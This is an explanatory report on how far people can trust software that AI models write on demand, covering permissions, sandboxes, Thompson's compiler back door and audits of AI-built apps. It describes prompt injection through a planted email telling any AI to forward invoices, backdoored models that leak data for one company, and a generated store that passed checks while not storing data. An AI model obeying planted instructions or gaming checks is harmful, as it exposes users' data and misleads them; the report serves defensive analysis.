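# Trusting software that an AI model writes on demand and its user did not write

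## What is on-demand software, and what does a person hand over by running it?

On-demand software is a program that an AI model writes when someone asks for it, for that person's immediate use. The model is a large language model, a system that produces text in reply to a prompt and is good at writing code. A user might type "add up the hours in these timesheets" and get, within a minute, a short program that opens the files, does the sum and prints the answer. Often nobody reads the program before it runs or keeps it afterwards. In this report, the *generator* is the model together with the service and standing instructions around it, and the *relying person* is whoever uses the program and bears its consequences without having written it.

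Most software is still written once, by a company or a group of volunteers, for many users. Ink & Switch's *Malleable Software*, a research lab's overview of its own projects, describes the usual product as "prefabricated applications" from distant developers, which users can complain about or work around but seldom change. The lab wants tools that people can reshape for themselves. On-demand software serves a similar aim by producing a new tool each time. The idea is a few years old. Vidan and Fiedler (2023), in *A Composable Just-In-Time Programming Framework with LLMs and FBP*, had users request code from ChatGPT in the middle of a task and run it at once inside a larger workflow. Since then, the main change has been how much a model can write in one go. In June 2026 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, wrote of software that "comes out on a tap" and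 of "bespoke single-use apps". People disagree about whether most software will become disposable.

### The forms it takes

The smallest form of on-demand software is a script that an assistant writes and runs inside a chat. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, a help page current in late 2026, explains that for some requests ChatGPT writes Python code and runs it in a workspace that keeps its state between steps. The code can use the files available to the session but cannot make requests to outside websites. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes much the same arrangement for Claude, and one of its sample requests is "Create an Excel spreadsheet to track monthly expenses". A user who types that wants a spreadsheet and may never notice that Claude wrote a program to build it.

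A larger form of on-demand software is a custom interface for a single question. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that answers a prompt with a complete web page. The model writes the page, a few small programs fix common errors in it, and the user's browser displays the result. A request to explain fractals produced a page with sliders, a dimension calculator and an explorer that redraws one fractal as the mouse moves over another. Generating a page often takes a minute or two, but human raters saw the pages without the wait. They preferred them to ordinary formatted text in 82.8% of comparisons. When the alternative was a page that hired web developers had built for the same prompt, raters preferred the developers' page half the time and the generated one 35.3% of the time. These ratings measure preference, so a page could rate well even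 if its calculator was wrong.

Other small apps are made by people who do not program, or who program but do not read the code the model gives them. Karpathy named the practice "vibe coding" in February 2025. He described accepting every change unread and pasting error messages back to the model until the program worked, and he thought this fine for throwaway weekend projects. Some of these apps stay in use for longer. In Techdirt's *How I Built A Task Management Tool For Almost Nothing* (2025), Mike Masnick described making his own task manager with "zero coding skills". In *Vibe coding, one year later*, Scheinfeldt (2026) described building a replacement for a swimming log with Claude. The log's developers were dropping the version for individuals, which he had used for years, and none of the alternatives could turn a typed workout into data. An app like that accumulates its owner's records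 for as long as the owner uses it.

On-demand software now extends to systems code, the software that other programs run on. A model can produce it from a specification, a written statement of what the program must and must not do. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) does this for key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a name and return it later. A person fills in three cards covering the required behaviour, the hardware and the expected traffic. A group of AI agents (models that take actions as well as produce text) then plans, codes, tests and criticises one version after another. The resulting stores beat the best existing product on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times, at a median cost of $63 each. When the traffic changes, the operator runs the process again to get a new store, a practice called regeneration. *Sharpen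 the Spec, Cut the Code* (2025) takes the same approach to a file system, the layer that organises files on a disk. Its developers add a feature by amending the specification, and the model rewrites the C code to match.

The weak point is whatever the specification leaves out. One card that Liu and colleagues wrote allowed 8 GB of memory. The first workable store used all 8 GB while idle and crashed within thirty seconds of testing. A human engineer would have left some headroom without being told to. The researchers fixed this by adding a line about headroom to the card.

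*A-JIT* (Marron and Barr, September 2026) proposes having an AI agent write code inside an application that is already running. A developer leaves a marked "hole" where a piece of code should go and attaches the conditions that the code must meet. In the paper's example, the missing code must convert a weather forecast from imperial to metric units and turn zero rainfall into an empty field. When the program reaches the hole, the system first looks for a stored example with the same input. If there is none, the embedded agent either supplies a result for that one input or writes the missing function. Automatic checks catch some mistakes. For example, they reject a forecast with its low and high temperatures swapped, because the low may not exceed the high.

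The proposal also covers people who never asked for a program. At a help desk, the agent would watch an operator copy data between systems, identify a recurring routine and build a tool for it. This stretches the definition of on-demand software, since the operator's behaviour takes the place of a request. Marron and Barr hold that such functions are always safe to use because their programming language, Bosque, keeps generated functions from having unintended effects on the rest of the application. This protects the other records but doesn't ensure that the number the function returns is correct. Their vision paper reports no measurements, so it is unknown how often an agent would fill a hole in the code correctly.

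### A tool that files an expense claim

Suppose a person asks an assistant for a tool that finds a year's receipts in a mailbox, totals them and submits an expense claim. The program might be a hundred lines long. Unlike a chart or a page about fractals, it submits a request for money in the person's name.

*Authority* is what a running program can read, change, send, spend or delete. This tool needs very little authority, but it gets much more if it runs on the person's laptop under their own login, with their mail and expense accounts signed in.

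| | What the task needs | What the program gets under the person's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | The messages that hold the year's receipts | The whole mailbox |
| Sending mail | Nothing | Messages in the person's name |
| Deleting | Nothing | Any message or file the person could delete |
| Expense system | One form | Whatever the person may file or change there |
| Saved passwords | Nothing | Those stored where the account can read them |

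The right-hand column varies with the operating system and the mail provider, and some systems ask the user again before releasing a saved password. But the column is long mainly because of *ambient authority*, the access a program has merely because of whose account it runs under. An expense tool can delete mail because it runs as a person who can, even though nobody decided that it should. Assistants with connected accounts can raise a similar problem. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT works with the permissions of the connected account and app. It therefore can't open files that the person couldn't open, but unless the app's own permissions are narrower, it can access the whole mailbox even when the task needs only one year's receipts.

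*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should get only the authority its task requires, which here means the middle column. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems in which several models pass work to one another, includes this principle in its requirements, so each delegation may narrow the scope of access but never widen it. It also requires that fixed infrastructure, never the model, decide who gets access, because "a hijacked model grants access". An attacker can hijack a model by *prompt injection*, which means planting text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. That text can be in a web page, a file or a message, including the many emails from strangers in a person's mailbox.

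Least privilege is harder to apply to the expense tool than the table suggests, because finding the messages that hold receipts means searching the others too. A person could narrow the search by date or sender, or let a separate trusted component search the messages and pass on only the receipts. Security engineers can also grant access to a single resource with a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names the resource and permits its use.

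A *sandbox* is an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, whatever its code attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three arrangements, and they differ a lot in what they expose:

- Code that Claude runs in an ordinary chat sits in a temporary container on the company's servers, with no access to the user's own disk.
- Claude Code, a tool for programmers, works on the user's machine and can reach its files, command line and network. An optional boundary allows reading, confines writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default.
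- The desktop version of Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, put a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on the user's desktop, and the only working files visible inside it were those in a folder the user had picked.

Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each cloud session runs in a fresh sandbox that the service destroys when the session ends, and the tokens that give access to connected accounts never enter the sandbox.

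A completely sealed container would make the expense tool safe but useless, because the tool could not reach the person's mailbox. The person has to connect the mailbox, which opens a path through the container's isolation. Anthropic warns administrators that such integrations can still carry network traffic after they switch off general network access. We can therefore conclude little from the fact that generated code "runs in a sandbox" unless we also know what the user has connected to it.

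The *trusted computing base* is the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. If the expense tool can reach the mailbox only through a connector that offers no delete command, the guarantee that it never deletes a message depends on the connector, the sandbox and the operating system, but not on the generated code. If the same code runs under the person's own login, without the connector or sandbox, it becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the guarantee depends on a hundred lines that nobody has read.

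In *code signing*, a publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a program so that the user's computer can check which publisher's key signed it and that nobody has altered the program since. Many computers would have made this check before first launching a commercial expense app, had the person bought one. A program with a valid signature can still be full of bugs or come from a dishonest publisher. A tool generated two minutes ago has no publisher in the usual sense, but the service that generated it could sign it to establish where the code came from.

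The last distinction is between trusting something and merely relying on it. To rely on a program is to let an outcome depend on it. To trust it, in the sense that matters here, is to rely on it with some reason to expect that it will do what it should. Someone who files the tool's total at five minutes to midnight because the deadline is at twelve is relying on it. Someone who first ran it on last year's mail and got the same figure as last year's hand-made claim has the beginnings of trust. (Confusingly, the "trusted" in "trusted computing base" means only that everything depends on the component, deservedly or not.)

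OpenAI advises users to review the generated code, the outputs and the assumptions before relying on a result. A person who cannot program can check only the outputs and the assistant's explanation, and the outputs can look right when the code is wrong. In Liu and colleagues' key-value experiments, one store suddenly became about six times faster and still passed every correctness check. A reviewer surprised by the gain read the code and found that the store had stopped storing the values. The test data followed a formula, so the program kept a 16-byte seed for each entry and recomputed the value on each read, a method that would have lost real data.

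The person with the expense claim delegates first to the generator and then to the code. The generator turns one sentence into code and, in doing so, settles questions the person never raised, such as whether a refund reduces the total or whether a December purchase with a January receipt belongs to this year. The code then acts on the mailbox and the claim form with whatever permissions its environment gives it. Being careful about one delegation does not make up for being careless about the other. A tool that can read only receipts and write only one form can still claim the wrong amount, and an excellent generator can still make an occasional mistake, which may run with permission to delete the mailbox. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026), which concerns models that develop software in teams, makes a closely related argument that a generated patch can stay the same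 while the structure of reliance around it changes, and that the evidence a user should demand changes with that structure. A programmer who reads a hundred lines of code and tries them on a copy of the mail needs little evidence. Someone who cannot read the same lines and runs them on the real mailbox needs much more, but usually has the least evidence to go on.

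## Which ordinary reasons for trusting software are missing?

Hardly anyone reads the code they run. A person who buys an expense app doesn't look at its source and probably couldn't follow it, but trusting the app is reasonable because other people have done work that makes it reliable. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (Acharya, 2025) lists review, testing and a known developer who stands behind the work as reasons to trust code written inside a company. The buyer of an app can rely on more: a named author, a signature, outside reviewers, many other users, a store or employer that vetted the product, and years of bug fixes.

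People can use a program without trusting it. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers who measure trust in coding assistants by how often programmers accept a suggestion, since a programmer short of time may accept code for other reasons. They borrow a distinction from philosophy between *well-grounded* trust, which matches how reliable the thing really is, and *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence. Someone who runs a correct program on a hunch may have well-grounded trust, but it isn't justified. The reasons on the buyer's list are evidence that can justify trust, and most of that evidence is gathered by strangers.

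### What is left of each ground

A name ties a program to its author's earlier work and gives the author something to lose. In the psychological model that Baltes and colleagues describe, people judge another party's ability, goodwill and integrity, and a reputation is evidence of all three. A program that a model has just written has no author in this sense. The company behind the generator has a name and plenty to lose, but its reputation comes from what the model writes across millions of requests, and the program on the user's screen is a new sample of that output.

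Khachaturov (2026), in *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture, says that "Compilation proves nothing" now that models can write code. A *compiler* is a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and it rejects code with grammatical errors. Successful compilation used to be weak evidence that a person had thought about the code, but models produce grammatical code very easily.

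The AI service could still sign the program to show where it came from, but nobody at the service has looked at the code, so the signature would not be evidence of what the program does.

Code review needs time and a second interested person. The expense tool may finish its work four minutes after the user requests it, before a friend who programs could read the code. Another model could read it in seconds, but the user would then be relying on two models whose work they can't judge.

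The largest loss is probably the crowd of other users who would find and report faults. If a fault spoils one run in 10,000, an app that people run a million times a day will show it about a hundred times a day. Someone will report it, and one repair will reach everybody. If a million people instead each run their own newly written program once that day, each with a different fault of the same rarity, about a hundred of them will still hit a fault. But no two will hit the same one, so their complaints won't reveal a shared fault that one repair could fix.

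Users can't learn much from running the program themselves either. If a program has run *n* times without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, assuming that the runs resemble one another and that somebody would have noticed a failure. Ten thousand clean runs put the limit at 0.03%, but a single clean run puts it at 95%, which is too high to be useful.

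App stores and employers vet products before people install them, and a store can withdraw an app that turns out to be harmful. Neither vets software written on demand, because it arrives inside a product they have already approved. An IT department that allows an assistant has in effect allowed every program the assistant will write, without seeing any of them. The department can still set conditions for the assistant, and Khachaturov advises treating generated code as external code even when it appears inside the organisation.

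The remaining reason is a history of repairs, which a new program lacks. An expense app that has been on sale for ten years has had to process refunds, foreign currencies and photographed receipts, and its developers have fixed what went wrong. A new program may handle the common cases because the model learned them from other people's code, but it has not been used with this user's mailbox or their employer's claim form.

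### Behaviour learned in use

In March 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch made this last loss central to an essay against the idea that software will become disposable. According to zby's long summary, *The Flawed Ephemeral Software Hypothesis*, Kirsch places software on two axes: how often someone regenerates the code, and how much survives from one version to the next (code, tests, logs, records of past failures). A conventional product is rarely regenerated, and much of it survives. In the strong form of the disposable-software idea, the code is regenerated continually, and the prompts, written specifications and logs persist instead.

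Kirsch thinks that position becomes unstable as a system gathers users, stored data and connections to other systems. Odd cases show up only in use. New code has to work with old records and with the undocumented quirks of the systems it connects to. People get used to where the buttons are. A description in ordinary language leaves some details unspecified, so two versions written from it can differ in those details.

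A team that regenerates its code must either relearn old lessons or record them in tests or incident histories. If it keeps those records, its software is no longer disposable. One of Kirsch's examples is a payments system that needs to handle several currencies. The team could have a model rewrite the module from updated prompts and records of past behaviour, but the new code would still have to work with the old data, and code that is almost right may corrupt that data without anyone noticing.

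Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes a small case of the same kind. A developer asked Claude for help when Vendetect, the security firm's tool for finding copied code, crashed. Claude blamed a function that called itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory, and rewrote it. This stopped the crash but left Vendetect's output empty. The original function was safe, because the structure of its input meant it could never call itself more than a few times. The tool's author knew this, and Claude had either missed it or not been convinced. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in capital letters. This is one anecdote about an edit, and regenerating the whole program would put more such knowledge at risk. The tests the author had kept also failed on the rewritten version, and a program loses that protection when nothing is kept from one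 version to the next.

Others expect disposable software to prevail. Seth's Blog's *Disposable software* (2026) predicts an explosion of temporary software that "will dwarf what came before", because a new program is now often easier to write than an old one is to maintain. In *Regenerative Software*, a series that includes the essay *Evaluations Are the Real Codebase*, Chad Fowler goes further and expects even the most durable systems to consist of code that is "meant to die". Fowler thinks the interfaces, the behaviour and the evaluations that check it should last.

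The prediction on Seth's Blog hardly conflicts with Kirsch's view, since Kirsch grants that one-off scripts, prototypes and light apps are already disposable. Billions of small programs could come and go while banks keep their ledgers. Kirsch and Fowler do disagree. Both would keep tests and interfaces, but Fowler would throw the code away, whereas Kirsch thinks open questions about behaviour are finally settled in the code. Their disagreement depends on whether people can write down, outside the program, everything it has come to handle. Liu and colleagues did this for one requirement when they added the memory-headroom line to their key-value card, but only after a crash showed them it was missing.

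Kirsch and Fowler are both forecasting, though Kirsch names results that would count against his forecast. Examples are critical systems running mainly on regenerated code without more incidents, or regulators accepting a record of prompts in place of the code.

zby, in *Ephemerality is safe where embedded operational knowledge has low reach*, offers a more useful dividing line for small tools. Throwing code away costs little when what it learned applies to a single query. A chart for tomorrow's meeting is like that. The expense tool is less clear. Suppose the person discovers that one hotel chain sends two receipts for every stay and corrects the program. If they never file another claim, nothing is lost when they delete it. If they ask for a new tool next year, they may claim for each hotel stay twice.

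### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, found a deeper problem in the tools that produce programs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), his Turing Award lecture, describes a back door that nobody can find by reading source code.

First, a program can print an exact copy of its own source, including any amount of extra material. Second, a compiler can pass on information that its source no longer contains. Programmers wrote the C compiler in C, so they use the existing compiler to translate each new version. Thompson's example is the vertical tab character, which C programmers write as \v. At first the compiler doesn't support it. Someone adds the character's number, 11, to the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The source can then define \v as \v, with no mention of 11, because each new compiler gets the number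 from the one before.

The attack uses the same trick for something worse:

1. Thompson adds a few lines to the compiler's source. When the compiler recognises that it is translating Unix's login program, these lines make login accept a password of Thompson's choosing as well as the user's own.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice that. Thompson therefore adds a second piece, which acts when the compiler is translating a compiler. It reproduces itself and the login trick in the result.
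3. Thompson compiles this doctored source once and installs the output as the official compiler.
4. Thompson deletes both pieces, so that the source is clean again.
5. Whenever someone compiles the clean source, the installed compiler puts both pieces back. Login keeps its back door too, although its own source was never touched.

Someone could now read every line of the source code for login and the compiler and find no sign of the back door. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

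David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a remedy that uses a second compiler from elsewhere. In the simplest case, the investigator uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source. The resulting compiler won't match the suspect file, because two compilers choose different machine instructions for the same source, but it should behave the same way. The investigator then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no back door, the output now matches it bit for bit. To hide a back door, an attacker would need to have subverted both compilers. Wheeler proved the method formally and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small malicious one.

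Passing the test shows only that the executable matches its source, so somebody still has to read the source. The test also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input.

### Where the comparison with a model holds and where it fails

As with Thompson's doctored compiler, people who use a model accept code from a producer they have not inspected. Mark Seemann, on the ploeh blog in April 2026, points out that nobody can review a model the way they review code, because it consists of billions of numerical weights. He advises treating its output as a contribution from a stranger on the internet. McDanel's *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) notes that an expert who took Thompson's compiler apart could find the instructions that planted the back door, whereas a tampered model has no such instructions. Such a model might write exploitable code only where a particular company's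 copyright notice appeared, and anyone who found the flaw could attribute it to an ordinary mistake by the model.

People disagree about how an attacker would get in. Seemann suspects that training is too unpredictable for anyone to plant a back door in the weights, and expects spyware in the software around the model instead. The security writer Bruce Schneier says that later rounds of training preserve back doors and compound earlier compromises (quoted in Sutter, 2025, *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and "trusting trust"*). *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) showed that contamination can take hold and persist in coding agents that rewrite themselves, though it is not certain to succeed, as Thompson's attack is.

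The comparison with a compiler fails because a request in English has no fixed meaning. The C language defines what a program means, so a compiler that changes that meaning has a bug. Trail of Bits gave three leading models of late 2025 a task that looks unambiguous, translating a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python. All three produced the obvious answer, and none mentioned that the two languages handle large numbers differently. C's whole numbers have a limited size, and the language leaves undefined what happens when the sum exceeds it, while Python's grow as needed. An exact translation would require knowing what the original programmer expected to happen at the limit, and a request like "Total my receipts" leaves far more open.

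Models also repeat themselves less reliably than compilers, though the difference is smaller than people often suppose. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports how many distinct files five models produced when they answered the same prompt 50 times, with three ways of arranging the tests. Mistral Medium produced between 42 and 50 different files and Claude Opus 4.5 between 3 and 10. RNJ-1, which the researchers ran themselves with random choice switched off, produced one or two. These counts treat a file as different even if only a variable name changed, and the variation the researchers describe was cosmetic. But *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ouyang and colleagues in which repeated requests to ChatGPT gave code that also varied in correctness. A service can reduce this variation, or save the program and run the saved copy next time, but neither step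 settles what the request meant.

This is why Wheeler's remedy has no direct counterpart for models. An investigator could give the same request to a second model and compare the two programs, but even trustworthy models often write different code, so a mismatch may only reflect different interpretations of the request.

A person relying on model-written software is better off than Thompson's audience in one respect. Thompson's login back door existed only in machine code, so reading the source could not reveal it. When a model writes a faulty or malicious program, the fault is in the text it produced, and a competent reader has a chance of finding it. Reading generated code is therefore of some use to people with the skill and time.

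*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, by Pranav V and colleagues, extends Thompson's concern to models by drawing two distinctions. The first is between *assistive* trust, where a person remains the main decision-maker, and *delegated* trust, where the agent acts with little human control before its output takes effect. The second is between *process* trust, which covers the back-and-forth of writing, testing and revising, and *propagated* trust, which covers output that other people or agents reuse after the session ends.

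Delegated and propagated trust can occur together or apart. An expense tool that files a claim unsupervised and is then deleted requires only delegated trust. If the person saves the tool and a colleague borrows it, the trust is also propagated. For delegated work, Pranav V and colleagues stress how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could detect and undo it. For propagated work, they also want evidence that the code's assumptions fit its surroundings, because later work will build on them. They add that a person learns little from checking one run if the next run behaves differently. The same reasoning counts against relying on last year's check of a tool that a model has since rewritten.

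The framework is conceptual, and Pranav V and colleagues state that they make no empirical claim. Nobody has yet tested whether sorting cases this way leads to better decisions. The framework also has no obvious place for users of on-demand software who can't program, because the parties who do the trusting in it are developers, AI agents and organisations.

### Ordinary software is unread too

A sceptic could reply that this comparison makes ordinary software seem more trustworthy than it is. Its users haven't read it either, and often its developers haven't read most of it, because they build modern programs largely from shared packages that strangers maintain. *Conjure*, a paper about a system of the same name, cites figures showing that anyone who installs an average package from npm, a public registry of such code, implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. It also cites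 a simple blog application with six direct dependencies that ends up with about 15,000 lines of other people's code.

Attackers have exploited trust based on reputation. In 2018 a new maintainer of event-stream, a package with two million weekly downloads, added code that stole cryptocurrency, and the code stayed there for two months. A contributor to xz, a compression library, spent two years earning the project's trust and in 2024 added a back door aimed at remote logins on most Linux systems.

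Buyers do overrate these grounds, as the objection holds, but a program that its user hasn't read still differs from one that nobody has read or used before. A developer found the xz back door after noticing that logins were taking half a second longer than they should. That was luck, but it depended on many people running the same software and knowing how it normally behaves. A program running for the first time has no earlier runs to compare against, so a similar delay would be hard to notice.

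*Conjure* also tests the claim that code written for one person or project can avoid the risks of shared packages. A developer describes a small function and gives a few examples of correct output. A model running on the developer's own machine writes the function, and a fixed checker rejects any code that imports a package, opens a file or calls certain system functions. If the code then passes the examples, the system stores it for reuse. Developers who generate a function instead of installing a package aren't exposed to malicious code in that package, and by the paper's estimate this would have avoided about 68% of some 3,800 security incidents in Python packages between 2023 and 2025.

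That estimate assumes that generated code could replace the packages concerned. In the 50 packages with the most reported vulnerabilities, 85% of those vulnerabilities were in functions that need the network, the operating system or code in another language, which *Conjure* can't supply. The model that wrote the functions solved 87 of 99 tasks within three attempts, but only 60% of the functions that passed their examples also passed the researchers' tests with random inputs. The model was small enough to run on a laptop, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models behind current assistants would perform.

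Most on-demand software doesn't work under *Conjure*'s restrictions, and the expense tool couldn't, since it has to reach a mailbox. Generated code normally imports shared packages, as other code does. It also adds a risk, which Khachaturov describes, because a model sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who predicts the name can register it and fill the package with malware, and the next person who follows the model's suggestion installs it.

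Even where the restrictions apply, they replace trust in many maintainers with trust in one model, and the paper concedes that this creates a single point of failure. In its example, a tampered model writes a text encoder that works on short inputs but makes an error at one particular length, leaking information through the output. One precaution the paper suggests is to have two independently trained models write the same function and to flag any difference in their results. This could expose tampering with one of the models, but not a mistake that both learned from the same public code.

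## How does generated code fail, and how often?

Suppose an AI-written expense tool claims for one hotel stay twice, or sends a copy of every invoice to a stranger. The model may have made a mistake, followed an instruction that somebody planted in material it read, or been compromised so that it works against its user. The faulty code could look the same in all three cases, but a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

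Mistakes come largely from what the request leaves out, such as where to keep the password for the expense system. If the generator writes the password into the program, the tool will work, but anyone who later gets the file can read the password. Because nobody intended the harm, tests, a second opinion or a better model might prevent it.

An attacker can also cause harm deliberately by planting an instruction in text the model reads. To learn what the receipts look like, the model might read a few messages from the mailbox, including one in which an attacker instructs any AI to add a line of code that forwards invoices to an outside address. If this prompt injection works, the finished tool may still total the receipts correctly and pass any test of the total. Keeping strangers' text away from the model while it writes the code, or giving the tool no way to send mail, would help more than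 such tests. Unless the tool itself calls a model each time it runs, emails that arrive after it is written are less dangerous, because ordinary code handles them as data.

A generator may be compromised before the user types anything, either because someone tampered with the model or the service around it, or because training left the model with aims that conflict with the user's. The expense tool might then leak data only for one company's staff, as in McDanel's example of a tampered model. Asking such a generator to check its own work would be pointless, so the user would need a check or limit that doesn't depend on it.

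Almost all the published numbers concern mistakes, or flaws that look like mistakes.

### An audit of 200 published apps

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited apps that AI had written almost entirely. They found 74,800 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with traces of Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable. After dropping trivial projects, enormous ones and tutorials, they kept only those in which an AI had made the first commit (a saved change) and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 apps, 96% of them web apps. The method misses apps whose owners removed the signature that the tools add to their commits.

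Deng and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 from the 984 web apps that were running at a public address. Two AI agents audited each app twice, under different sets of security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. After merging duplicates and discarding flaws that an AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an outsider could reach each flaw and tried to build a harmless probe of the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined the remaining flaws and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

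At least one flaw turned up in 182 of the 200 apps (91%), and the median flawed app had six. Deng and colleagues rated 18% of the flaws critical and another 47% high severity. The most common type, found in 64% of the apps, was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they have no right to.

Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 AI-generated apps but audited only 200, and about nine in ten of those had a security flaw. They chose the 200 at random, so the result is good evidence about the 984 web apps that were online, where the true share is probably between 86% and 94%. It is much weaker evidence about the other 8,000 or so, nearly all of which had no working public address. A press article, *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026), wrongly reports that the audit found flaws in nine in ten of more than 9,000 apps.

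The study also has no human baseline. Four AI audits might find many flaws in a web app that an amateur wrote by hand, too. Deng and colleagues cite figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security, showing that broken access control affects under 4% of applications. But they warn against a direct comparison because OWASP covers different software and finds flaws by different methods.

The researchers also read the code and project history behind each flaw to find its cause. More than half the flaws (55%) broke what they call hidden security rules, steps that a safe app needs but the request didn't mention. Another 15% came from designing the app as a demonstration. In one app, a note in the log-in code said to add password checking later. Nobody added it, and the live app let in anyone who typed a registered user's email address. In another, the agent began requiring an access key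 for new parts of the app but left 11 older parts open. Only about 1% of the flaws came from invented technical facts, such as a call to an encryption function that doesn't exist. Such inventions usually break the program, so somebody notices and fixes them.

Most of these flaws matter because strangers can reach the app, so a private script like the expense tool, with no log-in page and no visitors, would escape many of them. But the main cause, that the generator did only what the request mentioned, also applies to private scripts, where an omission might lead to a double claim or a deleted file. A security audit wouldn't count a wrong total, and a survey of public projects can't include a program that its user runs once and deletes.

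### Data left open to anyone

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral in early 2026. Its founder said that AI had written all its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers, browsing as ordinary visitors, took minutes to find a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. The database service, Supabase, designs such keys to be public, provided that the site's owner sets rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had none of these rules, which are called *row-level security*.

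Anyone with the key could read 1.5 million access tokens (which work like passwords) for the agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other services. They could also rewrite any post on the site. Because AI agents read those posts, an attacker could have used this configuration mistake to plant instructions for thousands of other people's agents.

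Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer on the evening of 31 January. The first fix came within two hours and protected the main tables, but the researchers could still edit posts, and they then found more exposed tables. The last fix came a little over three hours after first contact. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded apps.

Red Access, another security firm, searched more widely and found over 380,000 publicly reachable web assets built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Accounts differ on how many exposed sensitive corporate data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), which broke the story in May, put the number at about 5,000. According to Red Access's own contributed article in The Hacker News (2026), about 5,000 assets looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. TechTarget and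 Futurism's *Open Door Policy*, which relays a story in Wired, give a similar figure, 40% of 5,000. The lower figure is probably right, and is about half a percent of the assets Red Access found.

Half a percent isn't a failure rate either, since many of the 380,000 may have held nothing private. Axios independently confirmed some of the exposures, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with its customers. Red Access also found about the closest example of on-demand software in these surveys, an app for planning a couple's holiday in Belgium that contained their hotel and dinner reservations.

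The platforms disputed the findings. Base44 said that Red Access had withheld the addresses it needed to investigate, and that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Replit said that public apps are meant to be accessible, and that users can change the setting with one click. Red Access, which sells tools for controlling such apps, answered that some platforms publish an app unless its maker chooses otherwise. If so, an app with flawless code could still expose data because the person who asked for it never thought about who could open it.

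### Is code written by people any better?

Published failure rates for AI-written code vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Wessling in which 45% of samples failed security tests. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found high-severity or critical flaws in the vast majority of snippets from seven AI tools. Neither result shows whether a person would have done better at the same task.

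*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, September 2026) compared functions that people had written for public projects with functions that several AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The 787,562 pairs were in Python, Java and C, and each pair covered the same task, so differences in the tasks can't explain differences in the results. The AI functions were about half as long. A scanner for known weaknesses found more of them, and more severe ones, in the AI's Python and Java. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, people made more of the severe memory errors. The models were given only the description, while the human programmers knew the project around it. A model writing software from a one-sentence request has the same disadvantage.

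By contrast, a field study found suspicious code less often in AI agents' work than in people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) by five AI agents and human programmers between December 2024 and July 2025. Among the requests whose code Kraishan could scan, 2.9% of the agents' contained a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of the people's. However, people chose which tasks to give the agents and may have picked small, clear ones. The rate also differed widely between products. It was 1.6% for Cursor and 9.5% for Claude Code, whose requests were about eight times as long as the others.

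*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) used the same collection of pull requests to count changes that break other code relying on the project. Overall, the agents' rate of such changes was 3.45%, lower than people's, but it rose to 6.72% when agents reorganised existing code and 9.35% when they did routine upkeep. These higher rates suggest a risk for anyone who keeps a generated tool and asks for small changes to it.

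The result can also depend on the tool used to measure it. *The Illusion of Safety* applied several tools to the same C++ programs. Three freely downloadable models and human competitors had written these programs for 851 programming-contest tasks.

| Code compared | What counted as a problem | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions (Improta and colleagues) | The scanner found a known weakness | 8.0% (ChatGPT) | 5.6% |
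| Pull requests (Kraishan) | The text matched a risky pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| C++ programs (*The Illusion of Safety*) | A memory or arithmetic error occurred during a run | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| The same C++ programs | A code scanner, clang-tidy, gave a warning | 28–34% | 59% |
| The same C++ programs, where the tool reached a verdict | A mathematical search found an input that causes an error | 57% | 60% |

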